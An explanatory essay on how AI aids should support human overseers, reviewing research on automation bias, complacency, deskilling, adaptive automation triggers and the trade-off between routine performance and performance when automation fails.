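# When AI aids should help human overseers: routine operation and difficult cases

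## Two opposite ways to divide work between a person and an AI aid

A human overseer watches an automated system and steps in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an assigned person monitors the system's operation and output, and intervenes when professional judgment, a set criterion or the law calls for it. People have done this work for decades in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits, and they now do it for AI systems too. Overseers usually have help from aids, which are automated systems ranging from a simple alarm to a second AI that rates the first one's answers.

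Suppose a reviewer checks a thousand AI answers a day for a company's help service, and about ten of them are badly wrong. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has just under 29 seconds for each answer. The company can give her an AI aid that reads every answer and estimates whether it is right. The company then has to decide which answers the aid should handle.

Under one rule, the reviewer reads the ordinary answers herself, and the aid helps only in a contingency, a failure or emergency that interrupts normal work. For example, the queue may have doubled, or an answer may contradict the company's price list. Under the opposite rule, the aid clears the ordinary answers and passes the difficult ones to the reviewer. If it passes on fifty, she has nearly ten minutes for each. Engineers have built versions of both. Adaptive automation, in which the machine's share of the work changes during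 operation, can follow the first rule. Confidence-based routing, which uses the AI's judgment where its confidence is high and a person's where it is low, follows the second.

By keeping the aid in reserve, the company hopes the reviewer will stay in practice and know what a normal day's answers look like. This takes more of her time. It also assumes that either she will notice when she is in trouble and ask for help, or a trigger (the condition that makes the aid step in) will detect the contingency without her.

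Keeping the person in reserve lets the company use human time where it seems to matter most. This requires the aid to recognise the cases it would get wrong, because any answer it wrongly clears goes to the customer without human review. The rule also assumes that the reviewer does better than the aid on the fifty answers she receives, which is easy to take for granted.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, but it does not settle how to divide the work between the person and the AI aid. According to a legal talk in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' seminar report *Challenges of Human Oversight* (2025), the overseer must be able to stop the system or override its output, and the organisation that uses the system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act contains few technical design specifications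 and leaves it mainly to the system's developer to choose suitable measures. The talk also notes that, in general, monitoring can cover every output or only selected samples.

### Four meanings of "difficult"

A difficult case may be rare, hard for the AI, hard for the person, or high in stakes. These properties often occur separately. A customer's question about opening hours is rare if it is written in Faroese, but anyone who reads Faroese can check the answer in seconds, and a mistake would do little harm. A question about the highest safe daily dose of a common painkiller arrives every day. The AI will nearly always get it right and the reviewer can confirm the answer from the packet, but a wrong answer could put someone in hospital.

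The tasks that are hard for people only partly overlap with those that are hard for AI. In the Dutch word puzzles of *The Shared Word* (2026), models were generally more accurate on puzzles that more people had solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had got wrong. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), people easily found words such as "data" and "papa" in word puzzles, while the models missed them more than 92% of the time. The order of difficulty can also differ within a single kind of task. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares children with AI models that process images and text, and reports that flat shapes were easier than solid ones for the children to rotate mentally, while solid shapes were easier for the models.

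Under the person-in-reserve rule, the aid could send the reviewer the cases that people find hard, but the AI would have done better than she does on some of them. It could instead send the cases that are hard for the AI. Some of these may look trivial to her, which is fine, but the aid would have to reliably identify the cases it handles badly.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 language models to rate the difficulty of exam questions that had already been tested on real students. They compared the models' ratings with the students' results by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average over all models was 0.28, and GPT-5 reached 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The models' ratings also barely separated the questions they would get wrong from those they would get right. This gives a company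 good reason to measure whether its aid can spot its own errors before letting it choose what the reviewer sees. It doesn't refute the rule, because these models are now more than a year old and a difficulty rating for an exam question differs from a confidence score that engineers have tuned for routing.

A case can also be hard without anyone noticing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. For example, one program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

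Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They made at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases, but it was often the wrong check. In 23 cases they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. The billing fault, for example, would have shown up at once if they had tested a charge followed by an equal refund. In five more cases they produced output that revealed the defect but did not understand what it meant. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

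Both rules can fail in cases like these. An aid held in reserve until the reviewer asks for help won't be used, because a confident reviewer doesn't ask. If the aid instead approves the ordinary answers, it will approve these too if it judges them by the same surface signs.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The classic argument against keeping the person in reserve comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerns industrial control rooms. Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable, automates as much of the job as possible, and leaves the operator whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate. These leftover tasks are an arbitrary collection, and they tend to be the hard ones. Bainbridge sorted them into monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

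Taking over requires manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly. Inexperienced operators overshoot, correct, and overshoot again. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching the machine may perform like a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong with the process, which demands more skill than usual.

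Taking over also requires two kinds of knowledge. One is a long-term understanding of how the plant behaves. People acquire this only by acting and seeing the effect, and they retrieve it more easily the more often they use it. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first automated plants depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. The other is an up-to-date picture of the plant's state. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to build up that picture, but someone who must take over in seconds has no time to do so.

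Monitoring, one of the two tasks left to the operator, is harder than it may seem. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. An alarm can watch instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The deeper problem is that the plant's owners installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, yet they ask the operator to judge whether it decides well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The reviewer faces the same task whenever she checks an answer to a question she could not have answered herself.

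Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the largest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice.

She proposed remedies, and was frank about their limits:

- Operators need alarms for rare events that they must notice quickly, and if necessary alarms on the alarms, though a wall of flashing red lights confuses people.
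- Automatic systems should fail obviously. A good controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.
- If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even at some cost in efficiency.
- Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do, and if engineers cannot provide one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they should not build the plant.
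- Operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or failing that, practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general strategies.

She also warned against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often on purpose, since they would stop trusting it.

Some of the evidence in her paper favours keeping the aid in reserve. She cited one result in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand, and another in which control was better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. She took this to suggest that help is most useful when the workload is high. She added that the person must know which tasks the computer is handling at any moment, or the two will become as confused as a human team with no clear division of responsibility.

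The argument applies only partly to the reviewer. In Bainbridge's plants, the routine work was hands-on control, which kept operators busy and in practice. The reviewer's routine work is itself a kind of monitoring. She reads 990 sound answers to find ten bad ones, and research on vigilance gives little reason to expect her to stay alert until the afternoon. Keeping the aid in reserve would keep her in practice only if she did something more active for part of the day, such as answering some of the questions herself before reading the AI's answers.

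Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, judged in his own *Ironies of Automation* (2017) that the problems remained unresolved despite later research and accident investigations. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and ask a user for permission along the way. They write that users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

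### Lapses of attention and loss of skill

Later researchers used the term "degree of automation" for how much of a task the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At these stages, the reviewer's aid could highlight doubtful sentences, estimate the chance of an error, recommend rejection, or delete the answer by itself. Researchers also used the term "situation awareness" for the operator's grasp of what the system is doing now and what it will do next, which is similar to the running picture that Bainbridge's operators came in early to build.

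Complacency means watching a reliable system less closely than its actual failures warrant. Automation bias means relying on the aid's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It produces errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid gave no warning. Researchers distinguish the two concepts differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*.

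Over-reliance is the result that matters in practice. It occurs when a person accepts wrong output from the aid but would have done better alone. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), called it misuse. A reviewer who passes an error she could never have caught has not over-relied on the aid, because she would have done no better alone. Deskilling occurs when a person loses a skill because an aid now does the work. Mitchell and colleagues separately warn that newcomers who learn a job with an AI's help may never acquire the skill.

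Most of these terms describe something that goes wrong within minutes, but deskilling takes months. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) distinguish three kinds of reviewer: one who is skilled but has lost track of the situation, one who lets the aid decide, and one who no longer has the skill. They can look identical from outside because all three let the bad answer through. One way to tell them apart is to switch the aid off, tell the reviewer that the next fifty answers contain errors, and give her as long as she likes to check them. If she finds the errors, she still has the skill and the problem was her attention.

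Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found complacency in both novices and experts, typically when other tasks competed for their attention. Simple practice did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. A visible failure seems to make people more attentive, though perhaps not for long. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the speed of the decline is uncertain. These findings favor remedies that act at the moment of checking, such as a well-timed alarm, a failure that nobody can overlook, or fewer competing tasks.

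An alarm will not help a reviewer who looks at the error and can no longer recognise it. She needs regular practice without the aid, and some regulators require it. Gan and Gan note that US reactor operators keep an active licence only if they work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role each quarter.

Organisations without such a rule may let the skill go for sensible reasons. In Gan and Gan's mathematical model, *m* is the chance of missing an error while an automated checker is working, *K* is human skill and *G* is the checker's precision. More skill lowers *m*, but by less when the checker is better:

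∂²*m* / ∂*K* ∂*G* > 0

An organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the errors it prevents will therefore schedule less practice as its checker improves. In an illustrative example with assumed numbers, the organisation with the least precise checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker runs and 75.0% when it first fails. The organisation with the most precise checker does no routine practice, and catches 99.3% while the checker runs but 21.5% when it first fails. The condition does not always hold, because some tools make expert judgment more valuable.

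Retraining after the failure comes too late for the errors that arrive before it takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate that if new training takes four periods to have an effect and a tenth of existing skill fades in each period, a team that must never fall below a skill level of 1 has to start at 1.372.

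## Flight-simulator experiments that return a task to the operator

Bainbridge wanted operators to run the plant by hand for part of each shift. Adaptive automation builds a similar change into the machine. The computer takes on more of the work when the operator is busy and hands some of it back when things are quiet. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991) credits the engineer William Rouse with proposing it for pilots in 1988. Designers at the time usually made a permanent choice of which tasks the computer would do, which engineers call static automation. Pilots of highly automated aircraft sometimes lost track of what the system was doing, or struggled when they had to fly by hand again. With adaptive automation, a pilot could control a process when the workload was moderate and pass it to the computer when the workload peaked.

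Quiet periods matter too. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim of adaptive automation as keeping a person's workload within a "proper" range, because attention slips when there is too little to do.

This is one way of keeping an aid in reserve. The company's reviewer would read answers unaided on a slow morning, and the aid would start screening them when the queue doubled. But a badly wrong answer on a slow morning doesn't make her busier, so a workload trigger won't bring in the aid. She has to notice the error herself, and the design depends on the routine work keeping her alert enough to do so.

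### Ten minutes with the engine display

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested that assumption in a flight simulation. The participants, who were not professional pilots, worked through three 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand, managed the fuel, and monitored a computer that handled the engine display. The computer sometimes failed, and they had to notice when it did.

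In the model-based group, every participant took over the engine display from the computer for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In the performance-based group, only participants whose monitoring up to that point had fallen short of a set standard did so. In the control groups, the computer kept the engine display throughout. Participants who took over the display watched the computer for 40 minutes, did the task themselves for ten, and then watched the computer for another 40.

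All the groups had a low probability of detecting a failure during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, puts the improvement at about 66%. If that is a relative gain, an operator who had caught 30 of every 100 failures would then catch about 50.

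The performance-based group's improvement could be a statistical effect, because people who score badly once tend to do better next time by chance alone. The model-based group also improved, and this objection doesn't apply to it because everyone in that group got the task back regardless of their score.

It is less clear why the ten minutes helped. Farrell and Lewandowsky, in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), built a computer model of how people become complacent and recover. O'Hara and Higgins cite the paper's suggestion that people know and remember an automatic system's behaviour better if they take over from it now and then. A simpler explanation is that any change of routine makes people more alert. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the control groups had no change of routine. The difference would matter to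 the company, because if a change of routine is enough, a short break might work as well as an hour of unaided reviewing.

The result also concerns attention rather than skill. Parasuraman and colleagues measured whether participants noticed failures while the computer was in charge, which is a different ability from running the engines well by hand or correcting a fault. Forty minutes is also too short for anyone to forget how to read an engine display. The experiment therefore supports returning a task to the operator as a remedy for lapses of attention, at least over the 40 minutes that followed, but it doesn't show whether this prevents deskilling.

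The earlier Navy study by Parasuraman and colleagues did look at manual performance, though over similarly short periods. Twenty-four non-pilots did the same three kinds of task in four 30-minute sessions. In each session, they worked manually for ten minutes, had one or more tasks automated for ten, and then worked manually again. To get participants to supervise the automated task, the researchers asked them at the end of some blocks how many small deviations the automation had made. Participants reported about 40% of them.

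Participants' manual performance was no worse after the automated period than before it. Automation improved performance while it was on, but the gain was statistically reliable only early in the experiment. Participants got steadily better at the manual work, while performance in the automated blocks did not improve consistently. The researchers thought skill loss was more likely with long cycles, in which the computer does a task for long stretches and the person does it only briefly, but they tested only short cycles.

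### Handing the task back at the right time

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn described a follow-up experiment with 24 pilots in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume of conference papers, *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999). Each pilot flew a 60-minute simulation. Tracking was hard for the first 20 minutes, easier for the next 20 and hard again for the last 20, roughly matching the workload of take-off, cruise and landing.

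The researchers divided the pilots into three groups of eight. For one group, the computer held the altitude during the two hard phases, so the pilots had to steer in only one dimension. It then gave them the engine display as an extra task for ten minutes in the easy middle phase. A second group got the altitude help in the easy phase and the extra task in the hard phases, which the researchers called "clumsy automation". The third group had neither change.

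The pilots with well-timed changes did better than the other two groups on all three tasks and rated their workload lower. They also detected more engine failures, and they kept this advantage in the last phase, after the computer took the engine display back. The pilots with badly timed changes did no better than those with no changes, and did slightly worse on some measures.

This is good evidence that timing matters, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the ten minutes of manual work. In the last phase, the pilots with well-timed changes also had help with altitude, which left them more attention for the engines than the control group had. The experimenters also knew in advance which phases would be hard, while a system in real operation would have to detect them as it ran.

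Designers must choose what to hand over as well as when. The computer can take a whole task or only part of one, as the altitude hold did, or it can change the form of the task, for example from hand controls to voice. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, offered a provisional guideline from the Navy's research that designers should automate the harder or less rewarding tasks, because pilots are inclined to do the easier ones anyway. Bainbridge had complained of designers who automated the easier tasks and left the harder ones to the operator.

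### Six kinds of trigger

O'Hara and Higgins sort triggers into six kinds. The table applies them to the reviewer and gives a weakness of each.

| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator command | She presses a button for help | She may be too busy to press it, or unaware that she needs to |
| Measured performance | She misses several errors that the company planted as a test | Her work has already suffered by the time help arrives |
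| Physiological state | Her heart rate or brain activity suggests overload | Talking, moving or worrying can alter the same signals |
| System state | The AI that writes the answers switches to a backup model | The state of the machine may be a poor guide to hers |
| Event | The queue doubles | Help arrives whether or not she needs it |
| Hybrid | She misses planted errors while the queue is long | If the system requires both signs, it may act late or not at all |

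In an experiment by Kidwell and colleagues (2012), which O'Hara and Higgins describe, students supervised several simulated vehicles. They performed better and felt more confident when they chose the level of automation themselves than when the computer changed it according to their performance, but their workload was also higher. Operators have to make the effort to ask for help when they have the least to spare, and O'Hara and Higgins note that they sometimes decide not to ask.

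With a performance trigger, operators don't have to ask for help. In one of the better-controlled experiments in the review, students supervised simulated aircraft and ground vehicles while watching a map for changes. The computer began recognising targets for them only when they were missing too many changes. They noticed more changes this way than when the computer recognised targets all the time, and they reported less workload.

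This kind of trigger works only if the operator's performance can be measured. Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out that operators of highly automated systems make few visible responses, so the computer has little to measure. The same is true of the reviewer, who approves nearly everything, and an approval looks the same whether she has read the answer carefully or hardly at all. The company would have to plant errors in the queue to find out how carefully she reads.

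Physiological measurement could in principle give warning before performance drops. Sebok and colleagues (2003) tested this with students on a tracking task, recording brain activity from the scalp. For one group, the computer began to help when the recordings suggested rising workload. A second group received help on the same schedule as the first, regardless of their own brain activity, and a third received it at random. The first group tracked better than the other two and rated their workload lower. This design is stronger than most because the first two groups differed only in whether the timing of the help matched their own state. O'Hara and Higgins still doubt that such sensors would work in a control room, where operators walk about and talk to one another.

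Events and system states are easier to detect. A computer can count the targets on a radar screen without measuring the pilot. But the designer has to assume that more targets will overload the pilot, which may not be true of an experienced pilot on a good day.

Designers can also use the same kind of trigger to withdraw help. General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a system that can run much of normal operation automatically, but it returns to manual operation when the reactor shuts down suddenly or another abnormal condition arises. NuScale, which designs small reactors, planned an aid that would instead add help after a sudden shutdown, by silencing the affected reactor's alarms so that operators could concentrate on the important ones. A designer who has chosen a trigger therefore still has to decide whether it should shift work to the automation or back to the operator.

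Combining triggers may compensate for the weaknesses of each. Li and colleagues (2013) had students move a simulated robot arm with help that started either at the student's command or when performance dropped. The students generally performed better and had less workload than with fixed help or either trigger alone. When asked to choose between the two triggers, they preferred giving the command themselves, partly because the automatic changes sometimes confused them. O'Hara and Higgins think such combinations are promising but found too little research to recommend a particular one.

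### Who switches, and what the switch costs

Some researchers call a system adaptable if the operator makes the changes and adaptive if the computer does. O'Hara and Higgins use "adaptive" for both. Making the changes is extra work for the operator, but it means the operator knows what has changed. If the computer makes them, they may come as a surprise.

Even an expected change can interrupt someone's train of thought. Di Nocera and colleagues (2007) had students play Tetris while a display that predicted where each block would land came on or went off. Both changes disrupted the mental rotation that the game requires. Students did better when the display came on in a hard game or went off in an easy one, which fits the idea behind adaptive automation. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that students controlling a simulated ground vehicle did worse when the automation changed during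 busy periods. The researchers attributed this to distraction when the students already had too much to do.

These results create a problem for any aid that steps in at the peak, when the operator needs help most but is least able to adjust to a change. Stepping in slightly before the peak may work better, but it requires a trigger that can predict the peak.

A badly set trigger can make this much worse. If the aid starts when the reviewer's queue passes 100 answers and stops when it falls below 100, it might switch on and off every minute while the queue hovers around that number. Alarms have the same problem when a reading drifts back and forth across its limit. Designers can make the system wait until the new condition has lasted for a while, or set a minimum time between changes. O'Hara and Higgins found no research that established how long either period should be.

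Operators may also lose track of which tasks the system is handling, a problem known as mode confusion. Studies of cockpit automation have found that people often fail to notice when a system changes mode, and that the risk grows with the number of modes. In the reviewer's case, the aid might stop screening answers for dosage errors when the queue shortens. If she doesn't notice, she will assume the aid is still checking the doses, and nobody will check them. An aid that never screened for dosage errors would be safer, because she would know to look for them herself.

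Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, recommends a display that shows which tasks the aid is doing and why the allocation last changed, along with a quick way for the operator to reverse the change. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) suggest that people will more readily accept a computer that does what they have failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want, and that resistance to being stopped becomes a serious problem in emergency safety systems.

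### Normal and degraded conditions in the 2020 review

O'Hara and Higgins wanted to know whether adaptive automation would suit nuclear control rooms. They found very little research from the nuclear industry, so they drew mostly on simulations of drones, ground vehicles, air traffic control and driving.

In normal operation, adaptive automation generally improved performance, but several experiments compared it only with manual work, which weakens some of the evidence. In Wilson and Russell (2007), people controlling four simulated drones performed 50% better with extra help at moments of high workload than with no help, but constant help might have worked just as well.

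The findings on situation awareness and workload were mixed. O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation is likely to reduce workload compared with manual work but increase it compared with static automation. The second claim is doubtful, because at least three of the experiments they describe found lower workload with adaptive than with static automation.

Kaber and Endsley's 2004 experiment helps to separate the effect of switching between automation and manual work from the effect of the amount of automation. Students eliminated moving targets on a screen while monitoring a second display. The computer's share of the main task was low, intermediate or high, and periods of automation alternated with manual work on a fixed schedule. The amount of automation affected the main task more than the alternation did. Students performed best with a low level of automation and had better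 situation awareness with an intermediate one. The alternation mainly affected their workload and how well they monitored the second display.

The kind of help also mattered. In an air traffic control simulation by Kaber and colleagues (2005), adaptive automation was more effective when it gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed information or made decisions. An aid that estimates whether an AI's answer is right does analysis, so this result is mildly discouraging for the reviewer. However, a student simulation from 2005 is a poor guide to what a current AI can do. O'Hara and Higgins suspect that some of the disappointing results came from help that did not match the demands of the task. A direct test of this found that mismatched help was much less effective and sometimes added to the workload.

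There is much less evidence about degraded conditions. Higher degrees of automation tend to improve routine performance but worsen performance when the automation fails, and O'Hara and Higgins hoped that adaptive automation might reduce this trade-off. The only direct test they found was the 1996 engine-display experiment, and they called the support for this "quite limited". The follow-up with pilots adds some evidence, but it also measured only whether people detected failures, not how well they recovered from them. The studies in the review also dealt mostly with outright failures, and gradual degradation may be harder to notice.

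O'Hara and Higgins do not count changes on a fixed schedule as adaptive automation, because nothing about the operator or the plant triggers them. By that definition, the model-based group in the 1996 experiment did not have adaptive automation, since the researchers had decided beforehand when its members would get the engine display back. The group still improved, which suggests that organisations that cannot build a reliable trigger could get some of the benefit with a timetable. The pilot experiment suggests that the timetable should put the manual work in quiet periods.

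Most participants in these experiments were students with little training who used desktop simulations far simpler than a control room. Reactor operators work in trained crews and know their plant well, so they may be better at spotting a failure. But they also watch reliable equipment for years instead of an hour or two, which could make them worse at it.

### The missing evidence on skill

Johnson reviewed 35 experiments published between 2000 and 2025. None measured whether people kept their skills over the long term, and only two had participants do the task by hand afterwards. One found no significant difference in manual skill between participants who had received adaptive help and those who had received static help. The other suggested that manual performance declined slightly after adaptive help, because participants had practised the critical parts of the task less while the automation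 handled them.

The second result points to a risk in the basic design. If the aid always takes over when work becomes difficult, the operator practises only the easy parts. The reviewer might stay quick and accurate with ordinary questions about opening hours and refunds, yet never handle a doubled queue or a contradictory price list without help. Handing back tasks during quiet periods does not solve this, because few such difficulties arise then. She would need to practise them separately, perhaps on old cases with the aid switched off.

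Johnson's paper is more useful for this gap than for its averages. It reports that adaptive automation reduced workload by about half a standard deviation and improved task performance by about a third of one. But these figures combine comparisons with static automation and with manual work, so they don't isolate the effect of adapting. The paper lists only 22 references, so readers can't tell which 35 experiments went into the averages. It also gives the wrong title for Kaber and Endsley's 2004 paper.

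One older experiment gives some reason for optimism about operators' knowledge, if not their skill. Ryser (2003), as described by O'Hara and Higgins, trained operators on a simulated chemical plant. Some trained mainly with manual control, some mainly with high automation, and some with a level that varied between trials. The last group came to understand the automation's role best. The level did not change within a trial, so the experiment tested varied training rather than adaptive automation.

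Researchers would have to follow working operators for months to find out whether adaptive automation preserves skill. They could give one group regular periods of unaided work and let another keep the aid throughout, then give both groups difficult cases without the aid.

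## Nuclear control rooms and the cost of automation when it fails

O'Hara and Higgins hoped that adaptive automation might soften the trade-off between better routine performance and worse performance when the automation fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a computer that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. A highly automated version should help more than a simple one while it works, but leave surgeons worse off when it makes an error.

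For the company with the AI help service, this would make an aid's results on ordinary days a poor basis for choosing it. Suppose that on an ordinary day the reviewer catches one more bad answer with an aid that recommends approval or rejection than with one that only highlights doubtful sentences, but catches six fewer on a day when the aid goes wrong. If the aid goes wrong one day in seven, she catches the same number with either aid. If it goes wrong more often, she catches more with the simpler one. The company therefore needs to know the size and direction of both effects.

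### Eighteen experiments ordered by degree of automation

The main evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. An aid counted as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage of a task, or if it also took on a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the information.

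Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result. Two conditions got different ranks for the result only if the difference between them was statistically significant. The researchers then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The version that allows for tied results is:

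τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*P* × (*P* − *T*))

Here *P* is the number of pairs of conditions, *C* is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition had the higher result, *D* is the number in which it had the lower result, and *T* is the number of ties. If operators do equally well with two aids and significantly worse with a third, more automated one, then *P* is 3, *C* is 0, *D* is 2 and *T* is 1, so tau is −2/√6, or about −0.82. Tau would be the same whether the loss of performance was small or disastrous, as long as it was significant.

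The researchers averaged tau over the experiments that measured each outcome.

| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau | p-value | Individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | below 0.001 | 12 better, 3 no relation, 1 worse |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 | 6 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 | 5 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |
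| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 | 5 worse, 3 no relation, 1 better |

The evidence for better routine performance is strong. The other results are much less secure, because the researchers tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. Testing for effects in either direction would double the p-values, and only the result for routine performance would stay below the usual 0.05 threshold. The trade-off has somewhat better support. Nine experiments measured performance before and after a breakdown, and in eight of them more automation was associated more favourably with routine performance than with performance after the breakdown.

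The result for situation awareness is also hard to interpret because the researchers combined direct tests of what operators knew about the system with errors such as following wrong advice. An operator can follow wrong advice because she has lost track of the system, or because she knows its state and trusts the aid anyway.

Tau doesn't measure the size of an effect, so the company can't make its choice from these averages alone. They suggest that it should expect overseers to do worse on days when the aid fails, but they don't show whether that means one missed answer or six.

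### The line between informing and recommending

Onnasch and colleagues looked for conditions that made the trade-off worse. The operators' expertise and the number of tasks they had to do at once made no clear difference, though 18 experiments are too few to rule one out. The trade-off did seem worse when the more automated aid selected an action and the less automated one only analysed information. In the six experiments that made this comparison, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

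The researchers explain this with memory research, which has found that people better remember what they produce themselves. An operator who chooses each action learns more about the system than one who accepts recommendations. They therefore advised designers who worry about breakdowns to keep operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

The figure of −0.90 rests on little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same group in Berlin ran both. One is particularly useful here because it tested three aids on the same task. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, a small-scale version of control-room work. When an alarm came on, the students had to work out which of nine faults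 had occurred and send the right repair order. The repair took a minute, during which they controlled the affected part of the system by hand. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

One group of 14 students worked without an aid throughout. A second group's aid diagnosed the fault, a third group's also listed the actions to take, and a fourth group's carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. Everyone began with 40 minutes of manual work. The three groups with aids then used them for three 40-minute blocks, and the aid made its only wrong diagnosis near the end of the third. These groups finished with another block of manual work.

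| | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and recommendation | Diagnosis, recommendation and execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to identify a fault | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Average time oxygen was out of range | 142.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 103.1 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Manual control of oxygen after the aid was gone, compared with before | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

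Adding a recommendation to the diagnosis made almost no difference. The aid that also carried out the actions clearly helped while it worked, but only its users got worse at manual control. Manzey and colleagues describe the evidence for this decline as weak. The decline appeared in how well students kept the oxygen in range, but not in how often they diagnosed faults correctly.

In the meta-analysis, the experiment has a tau of −0.82 for performance after a breakdown. As in the worked example, tau takes this value when only the most automated aid worsens performance. The experiment therefore supports drawing the line between recommending an action and carrying it out, one stage later than Onnasch and colleagues proposed.

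Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) points to the same later stage. Thirty people did a demanding control task, with the work divided between person and computer in various ways. They gained most when the computer carried out the actions, but this also made it harder to recover when the automation failed. When the computer chose among the options, workload was lower and situation awareness was higher, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts lower situation awareness.

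The best support for the earlier line comes from experiments in which the aid gave wrong information instead of breaking down. Manzey and colleagues describe one by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with the aid that made recommendations. Rovira and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in an experiment on military command decisions.

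The students in Berlin were equally likely to follow a wrong diagnosis with all three aids, possibly because each fault had its own repair order, so a student who accepted the diagnosis had in effect accepted an action too. The reviewer is in much the same position. If the aid shows her that an answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, that is almost a recommendation to approve it. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI decision aids meant to support people's analysis often automate it unintentionally. To keep the reviewer thinking, the company would have to hold back the aid's overall estimate and show her only the evidence, such as the relevant line in the price list.

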